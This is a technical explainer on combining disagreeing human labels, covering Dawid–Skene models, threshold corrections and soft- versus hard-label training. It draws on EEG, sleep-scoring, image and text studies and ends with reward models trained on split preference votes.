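The Dawid–Skene method estimates the raters' accuracy and the correct answers together, without any answer key. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). It assumes that each item has one true class, which nobody observes. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer when a given class is the true one. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out, the probability that class *k* is true, given the votes, is proportional to

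*d*(*k*) × *A*₁(*x*₁ | *k*) × *A*₂(*x*₂ | *k*) × …

Here *d*(*k*) is how common class *k* is, and *A*₁(*x*₁ | *k*) is the chance that the first rater answers *x*₁ when the true class is *k*. The usual algorithm takes the vote shares as a first estimate of the truth and uses them to estimate each rater's confusion matrix. It then uses the matrices to recalculate the class probabilities for every item, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

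With six classes, a full confusion matrix has 30 free parameters per rater, too many to estimate from a few dozen votes. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes simpler versions, the simplest of which uses a single accuracy figure for each rater. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) combines each rater's matrix with one shared across raters to reduce overfitting.

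Even in the simplest version, the result can be far from the vote share. Suppose 20 raters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 percent of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Twelve say yes and eight say no. Each yes vote multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.7 / 0.3, and each no vote divides them by the same amount, so the eight no votes cancel eight of the yes votes. The remaining four yes votes give odds of (0.7 / 0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The probability that "yes" is correct is therefore about 0.97, although only 60 percent of the raters chose it.

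| Votes | Vote share of the majority | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 12 to 8 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 52 to 48 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Only the size of the lead in votes matters. The same is true of the softmax of the vote counts, which with two classes is equivalent to assuming independent raters who are each right 73 percent of the time.

A developer should be suspicious of the last row. If 100 independent raters were each right 70 percent of the time, about 70 would usually agree, and a split of 52 to 48 would almost never occur. Many such splits would mean that some items are much harder than others, or that they have no single right answer, and the 0.97 would be far too high.

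Shared errors have a similar effect. If the 20 raters came in five groups of four who always voted together, the 12 to 8 result would contain only five independent opinions, three against two, and the probability that the majority is right would fall to 0.70. EEG readers do share errors, as when about 17 of 20 specialists missed one patient's epilepsy. With 70 percent accuracy for each of the 20, the model would give odds of about 140,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong diagnosis.

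The 0.97 is the right target if the question has a factual answer and the raters' errors are independent, as they might be when people separately check whether a date is correct. The 0.60 is the right target if the developer wants to predict how people will answer. For some questions, such as whether a joke is funny, those answers may be the only thing to predict. A developer who isn't sure can calculate both. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, calculated smoothed vote shares and Dawid–Skene probabilities for 1,200 items and scored its classifiers against both.

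### Correcting for thresholds

When raters differ mainly in how readily they say yes, the developer can run the EEG calibration curve backwards. If raters with a threshold parameter of θ say yes to a fraction *y* of similar items, the corrected share *x* follows from

logit(*x*) = logit(*y*) − θ

Suppose raters with θ = 1, who say yes more readily than the group, say yes 73 percent of the time. The logit of 0.73 is about 1, so subtracting θ gives a corrected logit of about 0, which is a corrected share of about 50 percent.

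Most panels include both lenient and strict raters, so the developer looks for the share that would produce the observed number of yes votes. Suppose six lenient raters have θ = 1 and two strict raters have θ = −1. If the group's share were 50 percent, they would cast an average of 6 × 0.73 + 2 × 0.27, or 4.9, yes votes. Five yes votes out of eight, a raw share of 63 percent, therefore imply a corrected share of about 51 percent.

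This correction assumes that a rater leans the same way on every item and doesn't answer at random. Harid, Jing and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring expertise in identifying interictal epileptiform discharges*, allow for random error by adding noise to the evidence a rater compares with the threshold. They fitted the model to the judgments of 29 people who had each scored at least 850 waves. The median noise level was 1.26 for experts and 2.66 for novices.

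These figures can be used to estimate how much evidence a single vote provides. A rater with the experts' median noise and threshold would say yes 74 percent of the time to a wave that six of eight reference experts had accepted, and 14 percent of the time to one that only two had accepted. A typical novice would say yes 70 and 38 percent of the time. A yes from the expert therefore favours the first wave by about 5 to 1, and a yes from the novice by less than 2 to 1.

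Such estimates take a lot of data. Harid and colleagues needed about 250 answers per rater to measure precisely how much the rater leaned towards yes or no, and 549 to measure the rater's error rates as well. Many people who rate AI outputs never judge that many items of one kind, so a developer may have to estimate thresholds for groups of raters instead.

Feedback might also bring thresholds together before the vote. In the same study, nine experts took a test in which they saw a smiling or frowning face after each answer on which the reference experts had clearly leaned one way. These nine experts' thresholds ranged only from −0.25 to 0.41, while those of the eight reference experts ranged from −2.02 to 2.03. Nobody tested whether the feedback caused the difference. Both feedback and the formula only move raters towards the group's habits, and Harid and colleagues point out that it would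 be difficult to establish which threshold is "correct".

### Using the raters' own doubt

Letting raters say they are unsure gives the developer more information per vote. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had people look at images of digits and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. In one version of their method, a yes counts as 1 and an unsure as 0.5. They scale each person's numbers to add up to 1 and then average across people. An EEG reader who answered yes to seizure and unsure to LPD would contribute 0.67 for seizure and 0.33 for LPD.

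Pavlovic and colleagues chose words over percentages because people are poor at estimating their own confidence as a number. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) makes a similar point and adds that a developer may need several raters even when each one states probabilities. But 0.5 is only a convention, and the threshold problem returns in another form because people differ in how much doubt they need before they say "unsure". Pavlovic and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores these differences.

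How strongly a rater says a label applies is easy to confuse with doubt about whether it applies. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, asked three people to mark the emotions in each sentence of *The Old Man and the Sea* and rate their intensity from 0 to 10. A sentence can have several emotions, so each emotion has its own vote share and the shares need not add up to 1. Ohman and Koufakou also calculated shares weighted by intensity. With this weighting, an emotion that everyone rates 3 gets 0.3, and so does one that 30 percent of raters rate 10 and the rest rate 0. The same would happen with harm ratings, even though a mild harm that everyone sees calls for a different response from a severe one that few people notice.

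Ohman and Koufakou's data also show why a blank should not automatically count as a "no". One of their three raters labelled only 184 of the 1,677 sentences. If the other two both marked "fear" in a sentence she left blank, the share of raters choosing "fear" is 1.0 if her blank is treated as missing and 0.67 if it is treated as a "no". Ohman and Koufakou treated her blanks as missing because she seemed not to have engaged with the task. If some of them did mean "no emotion", the resulting shares are too high.

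### Keeping raters or groups separate

A developer can also train a model to predict each rater's answer and combine the predictions later, instead of merging the votes before training. *Labeler-hot Detection of EEG Epileptic Transients* (Czekaj, Ziembla and colleagues, 2019) did this for brief epileptic waves in infants' EEGs by giving the detector the identity of the rater who supplied each label. To score a new wave, the detector can predict every rater's label and average the results, or work without any rater's identity.

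Czekaj and colleagues also found that having three people label different stretches of EEG, with each label marked with the labeller's identity, improved the detector's average precision by about 2 percent over having all three label the same stretches and using the majority vote. About half the gain came from the greater variety of examples and half from the identities. The test labels were majority votes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector captured the differences between labellers correctly.

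Sudre, Gomez Anson and colleagues (2019), in *Let's agree to disagree*, checked this more directly with six raters who classified small lesions on brain scans. Their network predicted each rater's answer and the overall vote shares, and was penalized when the average of its individual predictions differed from its predicted shares. Without the penalty, it exaggerated how the raters agreed and disagreed with one another. The predictions also suggested that two raters were inconsistent, and both turned out to have had clinical retraining. The network predicted the shares better without these two raters, though perhaps partly because the remaining votes were easier to predict.

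Many AI projects collect too few votes from each person to make individual predictions, but they may collect enough from each group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends the Dawid–Skene approach to give each item one true answer per group. In the model, each rater either gives their group's answer or, with a probability specific to that rater, answers without regard to it. The model can then discount careless votes while preserving a consistent minority's answer.

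Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five votes per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, methods that assume a single truth got the minority's answer wrong more often. NUTMEG recovered both groups' answers, though the minority's less accurately. With five votes per item, about a third of the items would have none from the minority. The simulation also matched NUTMEG's assumptions, since the groups were known and the raters within each group agreed completely. Real groups are more mixed, and NUTMEG would treat a sincere dissenter within a group as careless.

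### One even split, four targets

Suppose someone asks an AI system how much of a common painkiller is safe to take. Answer A gives the figures with a warning, and answer B declines and recommends asking a pharmacist. Ten raters split 5 to 5 between them, so the vote share is (0.5, 0.5), but evidence from repeated ratings, clear test items and the raters' reasons could support quite different targets.

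| Cause of the split | Target for (A, B) | Do the EEG methods handle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the raters were careless | (0.999, 0.001) for a factual question, or (0.8, 0.2) to predict careful raters | Yes, if careful raters make independent errors |
| Raters have different thresholds for "harmful" | (0.73, 0.27) if the panel is stricter than the wider group | They can calculate the correction but not justify it |
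| Two groups have different values | (1, 0) for one group and (0, 1) for the other | Only in part, because they predict individual raters but then average them or test against a consensus |
| Both answers are equally good | A tie, with both answers marked acceptable | No, because each EEG segment has only one correct class |

Suppose five careless raters do no better than chance on clear items, while five careful raters are right 90 percent of the time and chose A by 4 to 1. If the choice depends on a fact, such as whether A's figures are correct, Dawid–Skene gives the careless raters' votes no weight, and the careful raters' three-vote lead produces odds of 9³, or 729 to 1, in favour of A. If the developer instead wants to know which answer careful people prefer, the target is the careful raters' vote share for A, 0.8, which is a rough estimate because it comes from five votes.

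Suppose all ten raters see the same small risk in A but have different limits, and each chooses B only if the risk exceeds their own limit. If they all have θ = 1 for calling an answer harmful, the correction lowers the share who object to A from 50 to 27 percent. If their average threshold matches the wider group's, the target stays near 0.5.

The argument for correcting for raters' thresholds in EEG is that raters should report what is in the recording, and a doctor can later weigh the harm of missing a seizure. But when people rate AI outputs, a low threshold for harm can express a rater's values, which the correction would replace with the group's average. A developer can reduce this problem by asking raters separately how much harm an answer could do and whether the system should give it. The correction is easier to defend for ratings of harm. The threshold for whether the system should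 answer is part of the rater's view, so the developer should keep it.

When raters disagree because their values differ, each group needs its own target. This would be the case if five raters put access to information first and all chose A, while five put caution first and all chose B. A Dawid–Skene model that assumes one true label per item would use the other items to estimate which group was more accurate and treat the other group's votes as errors. To get one target, the developer has to choose how much weight to give each group. If 80 percent of the system's users share the first group's values, weighting by users gives 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, even though the panel split evenly. Statistics can't settle whether users are the right people to count, or whether a majority should decide what the system tells everyone.

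**Equally good answers.** If every rater would accept either answer and has no preference, (0.5, 0.5) is a reasonable target. Forced votes may not split evenly, so the developer should offer a tie option and ask separately whether each answer is acceptable. Each answer would then get an acceptability share of 1.0, and the system could use either without disappointing any rater. If the raters were instead evenly split because their values differ, each answer would displease half of them.

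## Training classifiers on vote distributions

In experiments, training a classifier on soft labels instead of the winning class alone (hard labels) clearly brings its probabilities closer to the raters' votes. It also helps the classifier name the right class more often, but this gain is smaller and less consistent. Few of these experiments use EEGs, and SPaRCNet, the best-known classifier for the six EEG classes, was trained with hard labels for every segment that experts had scored.

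### How SPaRCNet's makers used both kinds of label

*Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity* explains that choice. SPaRCNet's developers defined the correct answer as the experts' majority label, so they expected a network trained on majority labels to predict it best. They used soft labels only for simulated votes, which were guesses about how experts would have scored segments they hadn't seen.

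The makers started with 9,129 segments that had at least ten votes from a group of 20 specialists. They copied each label to nearby segments in which the EEG pattern did not change, which gave them 71,982 segments. Half of the patients went into training and half into the test. Another 111,095 segments, many of them also copies, had at least three votes each. Training then went as follows:

1. The makers trained a first network on the well-scored segments, with hard labels.
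2. They used this network to place all the training segments on a two-dimensional map, with similar segments close together.
3. For each of the 20 experts, they gave every segment the expert hadn't scored the label of the nearest one the expert had. The simulated and real votes together gave each segment its soft label.
4. They trained a second network on the less well-scored segments, using both the hard labels from real votes and the soft labels from step 3.
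5. They trained the second network further on the well-scored segments, again with hard labels.

SPaRCNet's makers spread each expert's labels separately, so a lenient expert's simulated votes are lenient too. The soft labels keep some of the real differences between experts, along with any errors in the map. The last step may have removed some of those differences, because training on hard labels tends to make a network more certain. The makers don't describe a version trained on the experts' real vote shares, so we can't tell from SPaRCNet which kind of label works better.

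Their reasoning is plausible, but soft labels usually favour the same class as hard labels. Suppose ten experts vote on each of many similar segments, and each expert has a 70 percent chance of choosing seizure and a 30 percent chance of choosing LPD. The soft labels average 0.70 for seizure. If a coin toss settles ties, seizure wins the vote on about 90 percent of the segments, so the hard labels average 0.90. A network that learns either average will choose seizure, but the hard labels make it too confident.

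When the vote is close, soft labels can even identify the more popular class from fewer segments than hard labels. If experts would split 60/40, the majority vote of ten experts picks the less popular class on about 27 percent of segments. A developer who averaged the labels of similar segments would need about 50 percent more segments with hard labels than with soft ones to identify the more popular class equally reliably. At 70/30, the difference almost disappears. Soft labels should therefore improve accuracy mainly on items that are close to a tie.

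### The 2024 Kaggle contest

Some of SPaRCNet's developers helped organise the 2024 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, with a different goal from SPaRCNet's. Entrants had to predict the share of experts who voted for each of the six classes. Their score was the KL divergence of their predictions from the actual shares, so lower was better. *An Automated Classifier of Harmful Brain Activities for Clinical Usage* reports that 2,767 teams took part.

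Every test segment had votes from at least ten experts. About 40,000 training segments had 10 to 28 votes, but about 69,000 had only one to seven. With three votes, a class's share of the votes can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so many soft labels were crude.

Teams handled these segments in several ways. *HMSコンペ 11th Solution* (T88, 2024) describes how one member of the 11th-place team first dropped every segment with fewer than eight votes, which was enough for fourth place at the time. As other teams caught up, the member changed the model and trained it for ten passes on all the data, then for ten more on only the segments with at least eight votes. The score improved from 0.32 to about 0.26.

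The 15th-placed team kept segments with few votes but gave them less weight in the KL divergence, according to its description, *HMS Competition*. The team also replaced the experts' labels with an earlier model's predictions 15 percent of the time, to make its models more varied.

If a segment's weight equals its number of votes, a segment with 20 votes counts as much as 20 segments with one vote each. That may be too much, since a network learns more from votes spread over many segments than from the same number on one.

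*An Automated Classifier of Harmful Brain Activities for Clinical Usage* introduced VIPEEGNet in 2025, a model that combines both approaches. Its developers trained it for 15 passes on all the segments, weighted by number of votes, and then for five passes on the segments with at least ten votes, weighted equally. Its score would have placed it second, and it has less than 3 percent as many parameters as the winning entry.

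| Entry | Public test score | Final test score |
|---|---|---|
| 11th-placed team, early model, at least eight votes only | 0.32 | – |
| 11th-placed team, later model, all data and then at least eight votes | About 0.26 | – |
| 11th-placed team, final combination of models | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| VIPEEGNet | 0.223 | 0.273 |
| Winning team | 0.216 | 0.272 |

The improvement from 0.32 to 0.26 can't all be credited to how votes were handled, because the model changed too. Other design choices had effects of a similar size. Removing VIPEEGNet's pre-training on ordinary images raised its KL divergence from 0.216 to 0.258 in its developers' own tests. *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Approaches for Harmful Brain Activity Detection* (2024) also used the contest data. Its best network reached 0.24, while a small network that used only the EEG traces stayed above 0.5.

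Dropping segments with few votes also changed the mix of classes. Seizure was the top class in 29.5 percent of the segments with one to seven votes, but in only 1.5 percent of those with ten or more. A team that kept only the segments with ten or more votes lost 97 percent of its seizure examples. This may have helped its score, because the test segments also had at least ten votes and probably included few seizures. In a hospital, where a missed seizure can harm a patient, the same choice could be dangerous.

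The same problem can arise with ratings of AI outputs. If a project sends disputed answers to extra raters, a developer who keeps only the answers with many votes will mostly keep the disputed ones. It is safer to train on all the answers and check how the mix of answers changes with the number of votes.

Even a perfect model would not have scored zero. Suppose experts in general would split 60/30/10 on a segment, and a model predicts exactly that. A sample of ten experts will rarely vote in those proportions, so the model's KL divergence will average about 0.11 (using natural logarithms, as machine-learning software normally does). Chance in the test votes may therefore account for a good part of the winning score of 0.27.

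The contest shows that networks can learn to predict how experts' votes will split, but not that soft labels are better than hard ones, because none of these accounts compares the same network trained on each kind of label.

### Sleep recordings with several scorers

Sleep research offers a more direct comparison. To score a night's sleep, a specialist divides the recording, which includes an EEG, into 30-second stretches and labels each one as wakefulness, REM sleep, or non-REM stage N1, N2 or N3. In *Multi-Scored Sleep Databases* (2023), Fiorillo, Pedroncelli and colleagues trained two networks on three collections of recordings in which five or six people had scored each night.

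They compared majority labels with two ways of softening them. Both use the formula

(1 − α) × hard label + α × *s*

where α sets the amount of smoothing and *s* is the distribution mixed in. In uniform smoothing, *s* gives every stage the same probability. In the alternative, *s* is the scorers' vote shares. Suppose three scorers choose wake, one chooses N1 and one chooses N2. With α = 0.5, uniform smoothing gives wake 0.6 and every other stage 0.1, including two stages that nobody chose. Smoothing towards the votes gives wake 0.8, N1 0.1 and N2 0.1.

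The table shows how often each network matched the majority label. The numbers in brackets show how similar its probabilities were to the vote shares, with 1 as the maximum.

| Network and recordings | Hard labels | Uniform smoothing | Smoothing towards the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSleepNet-Lite, 70 patients with disordered breathing | 69.6% (0.77) | 74.8% (0.81) | 75.8% (0.84) |
| DeepSleepNet-Lite, 25 healthy people | 76.9% (0.82) | 75.3% (0.83) | 80.2% (0.87) |
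| DeepSleepNet-Lite, 55 patients with sleep apnoea | 77.3% (0.84) | 77.5% (0.86) | 79.4% (0.88) |
| SimpleSleepNet, 70 patients with disordered breathing | 81.8% (0.81) | 82.5% (0.81) | 83.1% (0.82) |
| SimpleSleepNet, 25 healthy people | 87.1% (0.89) | 87.6% (0.90) | 88.8% (0.91) |
| SimpleSleepNet, 55 patients with sleep apnoea | 85.3% (0.89) | 85.6% (0.89) | 86.8% (0.91) |

Smoothing towards the votes gave the best result on both measures in all six rows. It raised accuracy over hard labels by 1.3 to 6.2 percentage points, even though the test used the majority label. This is evidence that hard labels are not the best way to predict a majority. The comparison with uniform smoothing slightly favours the vote shares, because Fiorillo and colleagues tried ten values of α for the vote shares and five for uniform smoothing.

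Uniform smoothing, which makes the network less confident everywhere, accounted for between a fifth and a half of the gain in similarity. The rest came from teaching the network which parts of the recording scorers disagree on.

The results for calibration were mixed. Fiorillo and colleagues measured the gap between a network's confidence and how often it matched the majority. For DeepSleepNet-Lite, smoothing towards the votes nearly closed this gap on two collections but widened it from 0.10 to 0.19 on the third. On that collection, the network matched the majority 76 percent of the time, but its average confidence was only 57 percent.

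The scorers may explain this. Two of the six people who scored that collection matched the majority only about 40 percent of the time, with a kappa of about 0.1. Agreement that low between trained scorers could even mean a fault in the data files. Whatever the cause, their votes made clear stretches look ambiguous, and the network learned to predict uncertainty there. Developers should check for raters who rarely match the majority before training on vote shares.

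SimpleSleepNet, by contrast, was overconfident. On the patients with sleep apnoea, it worked best with α = 1, which means training on the vote shares alone, but its average confidence was still 99 percent. Agreement counts in *Personalized Scorer Modeling* (Hoseini, Baseri and colleagues, 2026) imply that the top stage received only about 86 percent of the votes on average in this collection. Fiorillo and colleagues attribute the excess confidence to overfitting. Training on soft labels thus doesn't always prevent overconfidence, so a developer has to check the network's predictions on new items.

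### Hard labels in recent EEG research

Many EEG researchers still train on hard labels. *Neonatal Seizure Detection Based on Spatiotemporal Feature Decoupling and Domain-Adversarial Learning* describes a detector trained on the majority vote of three experts, so a second of EEG counts as a seizure if at least two of them marked it. *GROND*, which describes a tool for measuring rhythmic and periodic patterns, sorts some of its segments by the majority of ten or more expert votes. In sleep research, *SLEEPYLAND* (2025) uses the spread of scorers' votes to test models.

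Some researchers keep hard labels but give more weight to items on which experts agree, according to the review *Automated Video-EEG Analysis in Epilepsy Studies* (2025). This reduces the influence of an item on which twenty experts split evenly. Weighting by the number of votes would increase that item's influence, because twenty votes give a precise estimate of how ambiguous it is. Weighting by agreement makes sense if disagreement is error, but the network then learns little about borderline cases.

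Hoseini and colleagues tried to build better hard labels for two of the sleep collections. For each scorer, they trained a program to predict that person's labels from the recording and noted which stages the program confused. They used these confusions to turn each scorer's label into probabilities, added the probabilities across scorers and kept the stage with the highest total.

Classifiers trained on the new labels were more accurate. The best one reached 86.1 percent on the healthy people, compared with 85.0 percent for the labels supplied with the data. But Hoseini and colleagues tested each classifier against the same kind of labels it was trained on, so the gain may only mean that the new labels are easier to predict. If every label were N2, for example, a classifier that always answered N2 would be 100 percent accurate. The method also favours predictable labels, because its probabilities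 depend on how well a program can reproduce each scorer's choices. On the healthy people, the best classifier did slightly worse with the new labels on N1, the stage that scorers dispute most.

No published study appears to have trained the same network on both hard and soft labels from the six-class EEG votes. The sleep results are the closest evidence, and the other comparisons come from images and text.

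### Comparisons on images and text

*Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared training on hard and soft labels using three datasets. In ChaosNLI, people judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in POPQUORN, they rate how polite a text is. The third dataset is a selection of photographs from CIFAR-10H, in which people sort small pictures into ten classes. The selection was made so that ambiguous pictures are well represented. The researchers kept a large pre-trained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, ten times for each kind of label.

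| Collection | Votes per item | KL divergence, hard → soft | Accuracy, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 50 | 0.596 → 0.406 | 78.5% → 78.1% |
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 0.367 → 0.319 | 51.8% → 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 on average | 0.430 → 0.361 | 52.0% → 52.0% |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the votes on all three collections. Accuracy improved on ChaosNLI and stayed about the same on the other two, where the small differences could be due to chance. KL divergence fell by 32 percent on the photographs, 13 percent on ChaosNLI and 16 percent on POPQUORN, an average of about 20 percent. Singh and colleagues give the average as 32 percent, which is the figure for the photographs alone.

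The models also became better at predicting which items divide people, though still not very good at it. The correlation between the entropy of a model's prediction and the entropy of the votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI, and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs. A correlation of 0.28 would be too weak to rely on when choosing which items need a human reviewer.

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained a whole network from scratch on CIFAR-10H and included more alternatives. Cross-entropy against the full vote shares fell from 0.73 with majority labels to 0.63 with uniform smoothing and 0.51 with soft labels. Uniform smoothing therefore provided nearly half of the improvement, as it did in some of the sleep experiments. But the network trained with uniform smoothing was slightly worse than the one trained on majority labels at recognising which pictures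 people disagree about. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 85.7 percent with majority labels to 86.9 percent with soft labels.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tested whether single random votes can replace the full soft label. When they drew a new vote for each picture on every pass through the data, the network did as well as one trained on the full vote shares. With only five votes per picture, drawing one at a time worked slightly better than using the shares, perhaps because the changing labels made inaccurate shares harder to memorise.

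The result depended on drawing new votes often. When the network trained on the same vote for 50 passes before the next draw, its cross-entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67. A developer with one vote per item has no new votes to draw, so using fewer passes over the data or more items would be safer.

### Soft labels or simply better labels

When researchers collect new votes, they may also correct wrong labels, so a network trained on the new soft labels could improve because of the corrections rather than the softness. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects by training networks on the original labels, the new majority labels or the new soft labels for their digit images and comparing the results.

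The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and artificial digits that a program had made deliberately ambiguous. About six people labeled each image. Their majority answer differed from the original label on about 3 percent of the handwritten digits and 33 percent of the artificial ones. The table gives the gains in accuracy across three networks, in percentage points, with the majority answer counted as correct.

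| Test images | Gain from the new majority labels | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, people agreed | −0.9 to 0.6 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Handwritten, people disagreed | −0.4 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 4.9 |
| Artificial, people agreed | 9.0 to 14.8 | 4.0 to 7.1 |
| Artificial, people disagreed | 0.7 to 4.4 | 4.4 to 6.3 |

Correcting the labels explains most of the gain on artificial digits that people agreed about. Comparing only the original labels with the new soft ones would have made all of that gain look like an effect of soft labels. On the other images, correction helped less, and soft labels usually provided most of the gain. Some of the gains on handwritten digits were small compared with the variation between training runs.

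KL divergence changed much more, but only where people disagreed. For LeNet, the most accurate of the three networks, soft labels lowered KL divergence from 1.66 to 0.67 on disputed handwritten digits and from 0.91 to 0.48 on disputed artificial ones. It hardly changed on images that everyone labelled the same way. An average over a dataset of mostly undisputed images could therefore hide the benefit.

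Six answers per image were enough to produce these gains, which is encouraging for developers who can't afford 50. However, Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming the results hold for medical images or language, where ambiguity has other causes.

### Matching raters and being right

Networks trained on soft labels achieve lower KL divergence partly because they are trained to minimise KL divergence from the vote shares, which is the same measure researchers then use to test them. Hard-label networks are trained on a different target, so they would be expected to score worse. The comparison is still informative because the test items are new, and the network has to predict which of them will divide people. A fairer comparison would also include a hard-label network whose confidence the researchers had lowered after training. The results with uniform smoothing suggest that this would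 close part of the gap.

Accuracy is a more independent test, but in most of these studies it only means agreement with the majority. On the artificial digits, networks scored higher when their training labels came from the same source as the test labels. A program had assigned the digits' original labels. LeNet networks trained on those labels matched them on 88 percent of the disputed images, but matched people's majority label on only 56 percent. Networks trained on people's soft labels matched the original labels on 59 percent and the majority label on 65 percent.

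The handwritten digits allow a better test, because their original labels record what the writer meant to write. On the disputed images, networks trained on people's soft labels identified the intended digit 0.9 to 3.9 percentage points more often than networks trained on their majority labels. They also did slightly better than networks trained on the intended digits. Here soft labels made the networks more accurate as well as closer to the raters, although the gains are modest and the task is simple.

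EEG researchers have no similar result for the six classes, which lack an outside standard. *Automated Video-EEG Analysis in Epilepsy Studies* raises the question of whether a model that agrees more closely with human labels is better in practice. If most specialists miss a patient's epilepsy, a network that predicts their votes perfectly will miss it too and assign most of the probability to the wrong label.

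The choice of label should therefore depend on how the developer will use the classifier's output. If a product only needs the most popular class and most items are clear, majority labels may do almost as well. Soft labels are more useful when the probability itself affects a decision, such as whether to send an EEG segment to a specialist or an AI answer to a human reviewer. A harm classifier trained on majority labels might give 0.9 to an answer that only 70 percent of raters consider harmful. If the developer sends only answers scored between 0.2 and 0.8 for review, that answer would not reach a reviewer.

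## Training reward models on split preferences

A developer can compare a classifier's probabilities directly with the raters' vote shares. A reward model instead gives each answer a score with no fixed unit, so training one on split votes requires a rule that links the difference between two answers' scores to the share of raters who prefer each.

### From vote shares to score gaps

The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If *d* is answer A's score minus answer B's, the probability that a rater prefers A is

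σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities.

Suppose a share *p* of raters prefer A. The soft-label loss is the cross-entropy between the vote shares and the model's prediction:

−*p* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*d*)

The slope of this loss with respect to *d* is σ(*d*) − *p*. As the gap widens, the loss falls until the predicted probability equals the vote share, and then it rises. At the minimum,

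*d* = logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A 90/10 split therefore gives a gap of 2.20, a 60/40 split gives 0.41, and an even split gives 0.

If the developer trains on the majority answer, *p* becomes 1 for both the 60/40 pair and the 90/10 pair. The slope is then σ(*d*) − 1, which is negative at every gap, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. Widening the gap from 2 to 4 cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02, but the loss never reaches zero. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) notes that the loss may have no minimum and adds a penalty on large scores to guarantee one. In practice, a developer also stops training after a limited time, which keeps the gap finite, but its size then depends partly on chance.

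The problem is taking the majority vote, not using hard labels. As with classifiers, one randomly chosen vote per pair works as well on average as the full vote share. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested how much such random votes reduce accuracy. They used a large reward model to assign a "true" preference share to each pair in a public collection, then trained two small models on labels of varying detail. The level of detail barely affected accuracy on new pairs from the same collection. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench, the smaller model reached 76.7 percent with random binary votes, 80.2 percent with a tie option, 81.0 percent with five levels and 81.9 percent with the exact shares.

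The number of pairs was the same each time, so the exact shares only added information about each pair, and the result doesn't weaken the case for spreading a fixed number of votes over many pairs. The shares also came from a reward model rather than from people, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a small panel's noisy vote share would help.

### Graded answers as soft labels

Llama 3's developers also collected finer labels than they used. According to Liu and colleagues, raters could call an answer "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better", but the developers then merged the top two levels and discarded every comparison at the other two.

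Liu and colleagues would keep all the levels and give each one a number for the soft-label loss. They also suggest telling raters what the numbers mean, for example that "slightly better" means 75 percent of the population would prefer this answer. A shared definition could stop raters trained by different companies from using the phrase differently. But it also asks raters to judge what most people would prefer, so a rater who dislikes answer A but thinks most people would like it should now choose A.

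This works only if raters' guesses about other people are right on average. Liu and colleagues compare it to a contest, described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was one pound off. Raters have less to go on, because the contestants could see the ox. If raters assume that others share their taste, their errors won't cancel out. No human raters have tried the guideline yet.

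Ties count as *p* = 0.5, and a moderate number of them seems useful. When Liu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the training pairs with ties, accuracy changed little, but the cross-entropy with the "true" shares fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for one model and from 6.48 to 0.60 for the other. The ties probably kept the gaps between scores from growing too wide. Training on ties alone gave accuracy no better than guessing, because a model can fit every tie by giving all answers the same score.

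### What one score cannot express

A reward gap of 0 between two answers can mean that raters don't care which one they get, or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. The reward model gives the same gap in both cases, even when the vote shares are exact.

The problem also affects other comparisons. Suppose half of the raters would give a blunt answer 4 points and the other half would give it −2, while everyone would give a dull answer 0 and a good answer 2. The raters then split evenly when they compare the blunt answer with either of the others, but they all prefer the good answer to the dull one. A reward model can match both even splits only by giving all three answers equal scores, which contradicts the unanimous preference. The soft-label loss is lowest when the model gets all three pairs wrong, predicting that the good answer beats the dull one 82 percent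 of the time and that the other two pairs split 68/32.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general result. If raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by their average share of the votes against the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, and it ignores how much each rater cares. They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Suppose the information lowers satisfaction by 1 point for 80 percent of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20 percent. Including it would raise average satisfaction by 1.2 points, but users would vote against it 80 to 20.

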